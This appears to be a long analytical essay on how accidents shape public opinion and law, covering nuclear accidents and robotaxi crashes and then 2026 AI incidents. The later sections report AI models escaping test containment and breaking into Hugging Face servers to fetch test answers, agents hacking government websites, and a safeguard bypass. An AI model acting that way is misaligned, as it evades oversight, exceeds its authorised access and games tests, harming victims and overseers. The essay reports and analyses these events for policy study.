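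The idea that governments control objects when they cannot reach the culprit fits only some of these cases. It fits the typewriters and the wartime radios, where officials didn't know whom to look for, and Harris, whom they caught but could hardly punish. It doesn't fit Port Arthur as well. The gunman was in custody the next morning and is serving life in prison, yet Australia banned the rifles anyway, presumably because no punishment could make up for 35 deaths or deter the next such person. At Sandy Hook the gunman killed himself, and Congress still did nothing. An unreachable culprit may strengthen the argument for controlling an object, but that isn't always enough to get a law passed.

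A more basic problem is selection bias in the list of cases. Writers remember Port Arthur and the anthrax letters partly because laws followed them. The Oregon salmonella attack is much less famous, although it made 34 times as many people ill as the letters did. Most histories of regulation also leave out products that people gave up without a ban, such as passenger airships. Advocates are selective too, and supporters of chip controls tend to bring up uranium while opponents tend to bring up encryption.

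Studying only the accidents that led to strict laws can make having a draft law ready look decisive. Suppose 100 serious accidents lead to ten strict laws, and someone already had a draft ready in all ten cases. If there was also a draft in 60 of the other 90 cases, then only 10 of the 70 accidents with a draft led to a law (14%), compared with none of the 30 without one. Having a draft still matters in this example, but it usually doesn't lead to a law.

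Like Birkland's work on disasters, *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), by Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin, starts from a whole class of events. It uses 25 years of state laws to examine what followed American mass shootings. A mass shooting in a state led to about 15% more gun bills the following year. The number of new laws loosening gun restrictions rose by 75% where Republicans controlled the legislature, while shootings had no significant effect on the laws passed where Democrats controlled it. Australia tightened its gun laws after a mass shooting, so looking at that case alone would have suggested the opposite result.

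## Do attitudes stay changed after an accident?

Laws can outlast the fear that produced them, so the only way to find out whether people are still afraid is to ask them. The most thorough polling is on nuclear power. Opposition usually rose after its three best-known accidents, and part of the rise wore off within about a year. Over the following decades, energy prices and worries about supply seem to have affected opinion more than memories of the accidents did. Polling on self-driving cars covers a much shorter period, but they are the closest comparison in which people blame a computer for physical injuries.

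### Three Mile Island

Harris polls regularly asked Americans whether they favoured building more nuclear power plants. Before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, supporters led opponents by 26 percentage points. Resources for the Future's *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, a review of more than 40 polls, reports that the lead shrank to 1 point shortly after the accident and recovered to 19 by August. In the autumn a presidential commission published its report on the accident, and twice in those weeks opponents outnumbered supporters. By January 1980 supporters led by 12 points. No reactor had failed in the meantime, so a burst of news about the old accident may have been enough to cause the autumn dip.

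Americans became more opposed to having a nuclear plant in their own area in the late 1970s, but most of that change probably came before the accident. Gallup found that opposition rose 15 points, from 45% in June 1976 to 60% in April 1979, days after the accident. But Harris had already found 56% opposed in October 1978, and when CBS News and the New York Times repeated the Harris question after the accident, the answers had hardly changed.

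Opinions about safety barely changed either. The share of Americans who called nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by 2 points between October 1978 and April 1979, and the share who called them very or somewhat safe also rose, from 64% to 67%. Resources for the Future suggests that the accident could support either view, since optimists noticed that the emergency systems had worked and pessimists thought that only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

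Reactions abroad varied even more. According to Resources for the Future's *The accident heard around the world*, opposition to nuclear power rose considerably in Canada and Sweden, hardly changed in Japan and West Germany, and if anything fell in France. In France, 76% called the accident serious or catastrophic, but opposition had been falling since 1977 and the accident did not stop the decline. Even the direction of some of these changes is uncertain. Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, cite research in which Swedish support for nuclear power rose.

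### Chernobyl

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe. Hohenemser and Renn, in *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk*, compared polls from 11 countries taken just before the accident, just after it and a year later. Opposition to nuclear power rose in all of them, by about 30 points in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia, 12 in France and 6 in the United States. A year later it had fallen in every country but was still above its old level everywhere, and almost half of the increase remained. In Yugoslavia, opposition was 42% before the accident, 78% three months after it and about 66% after a year.

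Opposition grew most in the countries that received the most radiation. The correlation between a country's average dose and its increase in opposition was 0.82 just after the accident and 0.79 a year later. Hohenemser and Renn took this as a sign that most people had judged the danger fairly accurately. They also considered that people might have been reacting to what their governments did. Countries with heavy fallout were more likely to restrict milk and vegetables, which would alarm people who had no idea of the dose.

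They also had a theory about whose minds stay changed, based on research after Three Mile Island. People who had no opinion before an accident may become opponents and remain so. Former supporters waver, but some return to their old view if the accident does not affect them personally. The lasting effect should then be largest in countries such as Greece and Yugoslavia, where up to 30% of people had been undecided, and the polls fitted that prediction. If the theory is right, an accident blamed on something most people have never thought about, such as an AI chip, could have a more lasting effect on attitudes than one blamed on something familiar. Applying the theory to AI is speculative, though, because it was tested on only about a dozen countries.

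A year may also be too short to judge. Verplanken (1989), in *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl*, questioned the same Dutch people before the accident and several times after it. Their opposition to nuclear power partly eased after the accident, then grew again, and was strongest at the end of 1987. Over the same period, they came to think a catastrophic accident was more and more likely.

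In June 1986, Gallup found that 73% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their area. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports 53% opposed and 45% in favour. Opposition is well below its 1986 peak but still above the 45% who were opposed in 1976, though Gallup changed the wording of the question in between.

### Fukushima

An earthquake and tsunami cut off power to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. Several reactors overheated, and more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes. That summer the polling firm GlobeScan interviewed 23,231 people in 23 countries for the BBC. It could compare the answers from eight of those countries with a 2005 poll. The table shows the share of people in six of those eight countries who opposed building new nuclear plants (GlobeScan, *Opposition to nuclear energy grows*, 2011).

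| Country | 2005 | 2011 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 51% | 82% | 31 |
| Russia | 61% | 80% | 19 |
| Germany | 73% | 90% | 17 |
| France | 66% | 83% | 17 |
| United States | 49% | 58% | 9 |
| Japan | 76% | 84% | 8 |

Japan, where the accident happened, had the smallest rise in opposition to new plants, partly because so many Japanese people already opposed them. The share who wanted to close every plant did rise, from 15% to 27%. Even so, Fukushima alone is unlikely to explain why opinion shifted four times as far in Mexico as in Japan. Six years passed between the two polls, so the shifts also include the effects of anything else that happened in those years.

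GlobeScan described the United States as an exception to the trend because support for new plants barely changed, from 40% to 39%. But American opposition to them rose by 9 points, as fewer people said they neither supported nor opposed them. A headline writer could accurately report either result.

Gallup polled Americans in early March 2011, just before the Fukushima accident, and found 57% in favour of nuclear power. Gallup's *Americans Still Favor Nuclear Power a Year After Fukushima* (2012) reported the same share among 1,024 adults a year later. Support may have dipped in between, but if so it had recovered. It had been 62% in 2010, so a pollster who compared only 2010 with 2012 would have wrongly blamed the accident for the 5-point drop.

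Surveying the same people repeatedly gives a better idea of how far their attitudes move. *Acceptance of nuclear power* (Siegrist and Visschers, 2013) reports on 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland who were surveyed in autumn 2010, in March 2011 just after the accident, and in October 2011. Acceptance fell moderately on average, but people's answers in the three rounds were closely correlated, so those who had liked nuclear power most before the accident generally still liked it most afterwards. *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Visschers and Siegrist, 2013) covers 790 people in what look like the first two rounds of the same survey. If they are, about four in ten dropped out before the third round, and the ones who stayed may not be typical.

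The widest comparison comes from Bauer and colleagues, who collected polls from 1977 to 2016. They measured acceptance as

acceptance = favour / (favour + oppose)

which leaves out people without an opinion. The median country's score fell by 0.11 after Three Mile Island, 0.33 after Chernobyl and 0.17 after Fukushima. A fall of 0.17 would take an evenly divided country to about one supporter for every two opponents. When they allowed for other differences between countries, the average effect of Fukushima came down to about 0.09.

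Countries that had reacted strongly to Chernobyl also tended to react strongly to Fukushima, with a correlation of 0.84. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to "cultural memory", the stories and images a country already has for interpreting a new accident. But the correlation rests on only 11 countries, and another factor, such as a strong environmental movement, could have produced both reactions.

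### Asking people what they used to think

Many of the most alarming figures after Fukushima came from polls conducted only after the accident. WIN-Gallup International's *Global Snap Poll on Tsunami in Japan* (2011) covered 47 countries between 21 March and 10 April, when the accident was already in the news. Respondents gave their current view of nuclear power and the view they recalled holding before the earthquake. According to totals in Together Magazine, support had fallen from 57% to 49% and opposition had risen from 32% to 43%.

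Kim, Kim and Kim (2013), in *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance*, used this poll to work out why attitudes had changed more in some of 42 countries than in others. They concluded, among other things, that government pressure on the media made the loss of support worse. Bauer and colleagues repeated the analysis with polls taken before the accident, and most of the explanations no longer held. They also found that people overestimate in retrospect how much their opinion has shifted. Verplanken had found much the same in the Netherlands, where the changes people reported in their own attitudes poorly matched the changes in their answers.

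The conclusions are fragile. For example, studies disagree about the effect of distance. Kim and colleagues found that people in countries further from Fukushima reacted more strongly. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, based on more than 23,000 people in 41 countries, found the opposite, and Bauer and colleagues found no reliable effect in either direction.

Another widely reported drop, from 54% to 38% in Ipsos' *Sharp World Wide Drop in Support for Nuclear Energy*, appears to have the same weakness. A later Ipsos poll of 18,000 people, reported by NS Energy, put support at 45%. The rise from 38% to 45% is based on two real polls, so it is better evidence of a recovery than the earlier drop is of a fall.

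Forty years after Chernobyl, 42% of the Germans who had heard of the accident said it had changed their attitude to nuclear power, though some of them must have been born after it (SINUS-Institut, *40 Jahre Tschernobyl*, 2026).

### When the law and the public part company

Germany had decided to give up nuclear power a decade before Fukushima. Angela Merkel's government postponed the closures in October 2010, but reversed itself after the accident five months later. It quickly shut seven of the country's 17 reactors and promised to close the rest by 2022. In a GlobeScan poll in the summer of 2011, 52% of Germans wanted every plant closed as soon as possible, twice the share in 2005. *Chernobyl and Germany* (Zinn, 2026) describes how Fukushima sped up a process that had been going on for decades. The last three plants closed in April 2023, a few months late.

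By then opinion had turned. *German poll* (Shelton, 2025) reported an Innofact survey in which 55% favoured returning to nuclear power. In March 2026, SINUS-Institut and YouGov asked 1,944 Germans about the nuclear exit, and 53% called it wrong and 40% right. Oddly, the people most likely to remember Chernobyl were also the most likely to regret the exit. Among those aged 70 or over, 60% called it wrong, compared with 38% of those under 30.

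Germany's nuclear policy has not changed with public opinion. In May 2026, according to Bundestag (2026), every other party on the parliament's economics committee recommended rejecting a motion on nuclear power from the far-right AfD, partly because they generally refuse to vote with the AfD. The governing coalition is also split, since most conservative voters say the exit was wrong and most Social Democrats say it was right. Engineers are already dismantling the reactors, and new ones would be expensive and take many years to build. People who regret the exit also don't necessarily want new reactors. When the same survey asked which sources should supply Germany's electricity, only 39% included nuclear power, behind solar, wind and water.

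Japan kept its reactors after the Fukushima accident and slowly restarted some of them. In the Asahi Shimbun newspaper's yearly poll, about 30% of people favoured restarts for most of the following decade, until energy prices rose with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Support reached 51% in February 2023, with 42% against (World Nuclear News, *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts*), and was 51% again in February 2026 (National Herald, *Japan slowly returns to nuclear power 15 years after Fukushima disaster*). A different poll found 44.7% in favour and 26.1% against, with many more people undecided (Jiji Press, *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants*, 2025).

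People who live near a reactor may see it differently. According to The Star's *Japan restarts world's biggest nuclear plant once again after hiccup* (2026), about 60% of residents around the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant opposed its restart and 37% supported it. The plant's owner, which also ran Fukushima Daiichi, switched on one of the seven reactors anyway. German policy has also gone against public opinion so far, in that case the opinion of a national majority.

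In the United States, supporters of new nuclear plants again outnumbered opponents within a year of Three Mile Island, yet regulators approved no new reactor between 1979 and 2012. Utilities had begun cancelling orders before the accident because costs were high and demand was growing slowly, and stricter safety rules afterward made reactors more expensive. Opinion later moved for reasons unrelated to safety. Support for nuclear power fell to 44% in 2016, when gas was cheap and there had been no new accident. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* put it at 61% in March 2025.

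A law on chips or data centres would be harder to undo if it required plants to be dismantled, because a government can repeal a registration rule with a vote but cannot reopen a plant it has taken apart.

### Self-driving cars

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but its software never recognised her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been streaming a television programme on a phone.

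AAA, an American motoring club, had been asking drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. These are some of its results.

| Survey | Afraid to ride | Since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| Late 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | Death in Tempe |
| January 2019 | 71% | |
| Early 2022 | 55% | |
| Early 2023 | 68% | |
| Early 2024 | 66% | California suspends Cruise |
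| Early 2025 | 61% | |

Fear rose by 10 points after Tempe, and most of the increase was still there nine months later. The accident probably caused some of the rise, but a Tesla using its driver-assistance system crashed in California five days later and killed its driver, so the April survey measured the reaction to both. Even after the rise, fear was lower than in early 2017. The largest rise in the table came between 2022 and 2023, without any single accident as famous as Tempe.

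The second accident happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The state said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety, in particular by not showing officials the full video at first, which Cruise disputed. Fear was slightly lower in AAA's next survey than in the one before. Cruise never recovered, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

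In November 2026 California barred the driverless cars of Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, from freeways. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026), several of the cars had driven into a construction closure on a freeway, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. The company paused freeway rides across the country but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

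Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. California's decision does not necessarily contradict that figure, because an average over all driving may be a poor guide to how the cars behave at a closed freeway. Still, the state acted though no one had been injured, while human drivers injure people on the same roads every day and keep their licences.

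Each time, the authorities acted against an operator. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests and let other companies continue theirs. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Cruise lost its permits while Waymo's cars kept running in the same city. None of these decisions restricted who could make, buy or own the computers inside the cars. Nvidia, whose processors Uber used, came under suspicion only briefly, and from investors. It paused its own road tests nine days after the crash in Tempe, and its shares fell by almost 8% that day.

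A regulator can punish one operator more easily when a rival is visibly doing better. Germany, by contrast, closed every reactor no matter who ran it. Finland was closer to the robotaxi cases. According to Bauer and colleagues, the Finns distinguished sharply between Japanese technology and their own, which let them keep trusting theirs. Car crashes also inspire much less dread than reactor accidents. An AI accident with many victims, in a field where every company seemed equally careless, might turn out more like the reactor accidents.

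### Reading a before-and-after poll

Two polls of different people can show that opinion changed between two dates, but not why, and a small difference may be due to chance. Gallup's margin of error is about 4 points for one poll of a thousand people, which makes the margin for the difference between two such polls √(4² + 4²), or roughly 5.7 points. AAA's 10-point rise after Tempe is larger than that, if its margins were similar, while the 2-point fall after California suspended Cruise could easily be due to chance.

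The effect of an accident is the change in opinion minus the change that would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the second change, so researchers estimate it from earlier polls or from a similar place that the accident did not affect. For example, the Tempe accident raised fear in AAA's surveys by more than 10 points if fear would otherwise have kept falling as it did in 2017, but by less if the 63% in late 2017 was an unusually low reading.

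The wording of a poll question can affect the result more than the accident does. In the polls after Three Mile Island, Resources for the Future found that opposition to new plants moved by 40 points depending on the safety assurances in the question. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary halt to new plants until the safety questions were answered, but only 21% to 26% objected to new licences if the government insisted on better standards. Campaigners for a moratorium on data centres and the industry could likewise each get a majority by choosing the wording that suits them.

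Changes in the answer options cause similar problems. AAA's surveys from 2020 on include many people who were unsure. Earlier respondents had to choose, which may partly explain why the later figures for fear are lower. Leaving out undecided respondents, as Bauer and colleagues did, can also hide a change. In the Jiji Press polls, support for restarting reactors fell from 48.4% in July 2022 to 44.7% in December 2025, but the acceptance score was 0.63 both times because opposition also fell.

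Surveying the same people twice shows whose attitudes changed and avoids chance differences between two samples. Other news can still affect the answers, though, and some people stop responding. The first survey also has to take place before the accident, as the Swiss one did by luck. Likewise, researchers polling people about AI will need to ask identically worded questions several times before an incident.

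Researchers would also need questions that separate distrust of a self-driving car's computer, its software and the company that runs it. A person who is afraid to ride in the car might distrust any of the three, and AAA's question doesn't distinguish between them.

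## What did the AI incidents of 2026 change?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped the system meant to contain them and broke into another company's servers. In September, OpenAI admitted that its models had also entered Australian government websites without permission. Neither case led to reported injuries. Officials in Washington and Canberra still reacted, mostly blaming the models or the company and hardly mentioning the chips and data centres that ran the models.

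### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) says that an intrusion into the company's systems lasted from 9 to 13 July and that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The company reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models.

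OpenAI had been running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find weaknesses in software and exploit them by itself. To see the most its models could do, the company left off some of the safeguards it uses in released products. The models had no direct access to the internet, but they spent a substantial amount of computing power looking for a way online and found one. They then inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test and broke into its servers to get them. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

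GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release both took part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI identified the prototype as the main driver of the intrusion in a longer report published in August, which was covered in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had also found evidence that its training may have accidentally rewarded some of the behaviour behind the break-in. In one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings.

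Security staff at both companies noticed the activity. Hugging Face was already containing it, with the help of open-source AI models, when OpenAI got in touch. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told reporters that he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, and he argued in OpenAI's statement that every defender should have broad access to AI. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face special access to its models for defence. Unlike people who lived near Three Mile Island, who did not ask for more reactors, the victim of this break-in wanted more people to have capable AI, which needs chips to run.

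OpenAI shut down the prototype, encrypted it and restricted access to it. It also tightened the controls on its research systems, which slowed its research somewhat, and brought in outside firms to check its account of what had happened. These were changes to how one company runs its tests. The outside firms were still working on their review at the end of July, and much of what is known about events inside OpenAI's network comes from OpenAI.

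### Agents on government websites

The Australian case began before the Hugging Face case, but the public heard about it later. On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reported that the agent had been researching public spending on medicines. That task is much more ordinary than a hacking test, which makes the case more like the invented hospital outage.

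*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breaches in August and told the Australian authorities only in September, through a general email address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breaches public on 23 September. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the portal contained private information, but the agents did not reach anyone's medical records. Albanese called the incident "obviously unacceptable" and said it had not compromised the government's wider network.

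In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for what its models did and for its own response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company promised money for cyber defences and a local task force, and calls the June breach the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. On 2 October the company disclosed another breach, reported in ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). Four days later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted to Australian lawmakers that the company had handled the matter badly.

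The delay gave Australians a complaint unrelated to AI. A company had known for weeks that it had got into a government system and had not properly told the government. Cruise had similarly made its position worse through its dealings with California officials. When a company conceals an incident, or is even just slow to report it, people direct their anger at the company rather than the technology.

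The American disclosures were broader but vaguer. The News International's *OpenAI reveals how its AI agents went rogue on US government websites* (2026) reported on 26 September that OpenAI's agents might have interacted improperly with the websites of dozens of institutions around the world. The institutions included the Census Bureau, the Education Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. OpenAI found no misuse of SEC passwords and no leak of non-public SEC information. Transluce, an AI research lab, reported that OpenAI's agents had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at websites in five states.

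The phrase "hacking a government website" covers very different events. In Australia, an agent got past security into a portal containing private data. OpenAI's spokesperson suggested that in some of the other cases, the organisation might decide the information was meant to be public. A count of affected institutions that gives both kinds of case the same weight is a poor measure of harm.

The News International reported that models from Google, Meta and Anthropic, like OpenAI's, had tried to hack websites in recent months. California could suspend Cruise and leave Waymo alone, but when agents from four companies misbehave in similar ways, a rule for all powerful models looks more like a solution than punishing one company does.

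### The June order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order was not a response to the break-in. It applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for all customers to comply. A US official confirmed the letter to reporters, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

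The order came six days before the breach in Australia and almost four weeks before the one at Hugging Face, so neither can have caused it. The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards on Fable, which are meant to keep ordinary users from the underlying model's hacking abilities. The company replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other companies' models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the method down, and the government did not publish its side. The department lifted the restrictions after 18 days, following a review described in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Access began to return on 1 July.

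Fear of hacking may not have been the only motive for the order. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts. Some observers saw the order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had provoked it by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

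Export controls were designed for physical goods, though the United States had applied them to encryption software before. For 18 days it treated one of Anthropic's models in much the same way, as an object too dangerous for foreigners to use. It did not restrict the chips that the model ran on, and Anthropic kept running its other models.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement. Politico linked the bill to the hack in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, the sponsors presented the bill as a response to both the hack and the "awkward" use of an export law against Anthropic.

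However, the draft on Lieu's website is date-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's statement and eight days before OpenAI's. The sponsors had already written it when the news arrived, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict, so the incident can explain the bill's publicity much better than its contents.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about them. After such an incident, the department's secretary could order a shutdown. A company could ask for the order to be reconsidered, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The maximum penalty would be $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order and $2 million a day for breaking the other rules.

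Whether any of this would have applied in July depends on what counts as a "covered incident". The bill lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from whatever is monitoring it
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

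All four count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. A good test provokes bad behaviour, and a company that had to report every failed test might run fewer of them. The exemption therefore makes sense in general, but the models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time.

A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the models left the test system. The bill defines red-teaming as something done in a controlled environment. Hugging Face's live servers were not one, and the company had not agreed to take part.

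A lawyer for OpenAI could point to the words "or other structured testing". The bill treats red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment and meets two further conditions. Other structured testing presumably need not meet all three, so a test might still count as a test after it got out of control. A second difficulty is that loss of control requires a goal that the developer did not intend. OpenAI had intended the models to solve ExploitGym, and they were still working on it when they entered Hugging Face's servers, although OpenAI hadn't intended them to solve it that way. Some of the bill's other examples of loss of control fit better, such as a system changing its safety restrictions without permission.

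The first reading seems closer to what the sponsors wanted, since they named the break-in as a reason for the bill, but the wording could also support the second. A court might never have to choose between them, because the bill covers only companies that offer the model to customers and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The research prototype had no customers. GPT-5.6 Sol could fail the revenue test if a court looked at each version separately, because a new version has no earnings from the year before. The department could close these gaps, since the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. The bill does not require updates to the separate definition that contains the testing exemption.

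The Australian case fits the exemption less clearly. OpenAI said it happened "during internal training and evaluation". Evaluation may count as structured testing, but it is less clear that training a model does. If the bill had applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days after discovering the incident in August to file a report. That report would have gone to Washington, and the bill would not have required the company to tell Australia.

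Even a bill without the exemption would have done little about the break-in itself. Hugging Face had stopped it by 13 July, and OpenAI then shut down the prototype voluntarily. A shutdown order is useful when a company refuses or delays, and OpenAI did neither. The reporting rule would have been more useful, particularly for the government websites.

By early August the sponsors had more examples to cite. Ted Lieu's office (2026) posted an interview in which Lieu said that Congress needed to pass the bill that year because AI agents were continuing to carry out hacks. Congress had not passed it by early December. If it did not pass before the new Congress met in January, it would lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

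### The Senate draft and the White House accord

The Senate's September draft, which includes a power to block unsafe models and a duty of care, has similar targets. A well-written duty of care might deal with the July case more easily than the Kill Switch Act would, because it would raise the question of whether OpenAI had taken reasonable steps to contain a test of hacking skills. The warning signs in OpenAI's own August report would then be evidence against the company. Delangue's view that nobody meant any harm would not settle the matter, because a company can be careless without being malicious.

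The White House preferred voluntary promises, and on 29 September President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reported the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

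The accord treats Nvidia, the country's leading chip designer, as another AI company with procedures to improve, rather than treating chips as part of the danger. Nvidia made the same promises about safety teams and auditors as the other companies, and nothing in those promises limits who can buy its chips or requires anyone to register one.

It is also hard to tell how much the break-ins contributed to the accord. The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's July statement and within a week of the Australian disclosure, but negotiations among six large companies and a government probably took longer than a week. There was also other alarming news about AI in September.

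### What the polls can and cannot show

Americans were worried about AI well before these incidents. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited, more concerned, or equally both. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Adults surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 10,260 |
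| December 2022 | 38% | 11,004 |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 11,201 |
| August 2024 | 51% | 5,410 |
| June 2025 | 50% | 5,023 |

Almost all of the rise happened between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023. No famous AI accident happened in those months, but ChatGPT had just come out and millions of people were trying it. The figure then stayed flat for two years. Fear of self-driving cars had also jumped without a famous accident, which suggests that a new technology can worry people simply by becoming part of their lives.

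Pew's question is too general to be a good measure of concern about hacking, because people worried about losing a job, cheating in schools or computers taking over would all give the same answer. It doesn't mention hardware either.

Two polls from October 2026 were taken after the break-ins became public. The AP-NORC Center summarized its finding in the title *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. In the other poll, by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

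The 40-point gap between those two answers would probably have existed even if AI hadn't hacked secure systems that summer. Hacking is common, while extinction is unprecedented, and people had been hearing about AI's hacking skills since the spring, when Anthropic said that Mythos was too dangerous to release widely. The summer's incidents may still have shaped the answers, since anyone who followed the news could recall an example, but one poll of worry in October can't show how much of the 73% was already worried in June.

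A third of respondents saw a high risk of extinction, but older polls don't show whether this is new. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI might cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The difference between 46% and 33% doesn't show that people became less worried, because the polls asked different questions, and people can be somewhat concerned about a disaster without thinking the risk is high.

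Support for particular laws depends even more on how the question is worded. Lieu's office cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulating AI, in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed way to shut powerful models down. The press release gave neither the poll's date nor its wording. Few people are likely to oppose an off switch when no drawbacks are mentioned. The poll is decent evidence that few voters oppose the idea, but it does little to show that the break-in made it popular.

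### Other reasons for alarm in 2026

If a pollster had asked the same questions in June and October and found that worry about AI had risen, the break-ins would be one of several possible explanations.

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to the risks of AI then surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

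These warnings were mostly about what future systems might do, so they seem more likely to have affected answers about extinction, and the break-ins answers about hacking. This is only a guess, since someone who hears that an AI model escaped from a test may also start to think about extinction. The two kinds of news could also have reinforced each other. A warning from a company insider is more believable after an incident at a similar company, and the incidents may have encouraged some insiders to speak. If so, subtracting the effect of the warnings would understate the incidents' importance.

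August is the best month for measuring the effect of the July break-in alone, because OpenAI had explained what happened by then and the Australian disclosure and the resignations had not yet taken place. But OpenAI also published its long report that month, and other companies' agents were in the news. By October, a single national poll could not separate the causes.

The election campaign may also have affected attitudes toward AI. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, described how candidates of both parties campaigned on jobs lost to AI, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. These issues have little to do with models escaping from tests, so somebody who decided in October that AI was moving too fast may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than the escapes.

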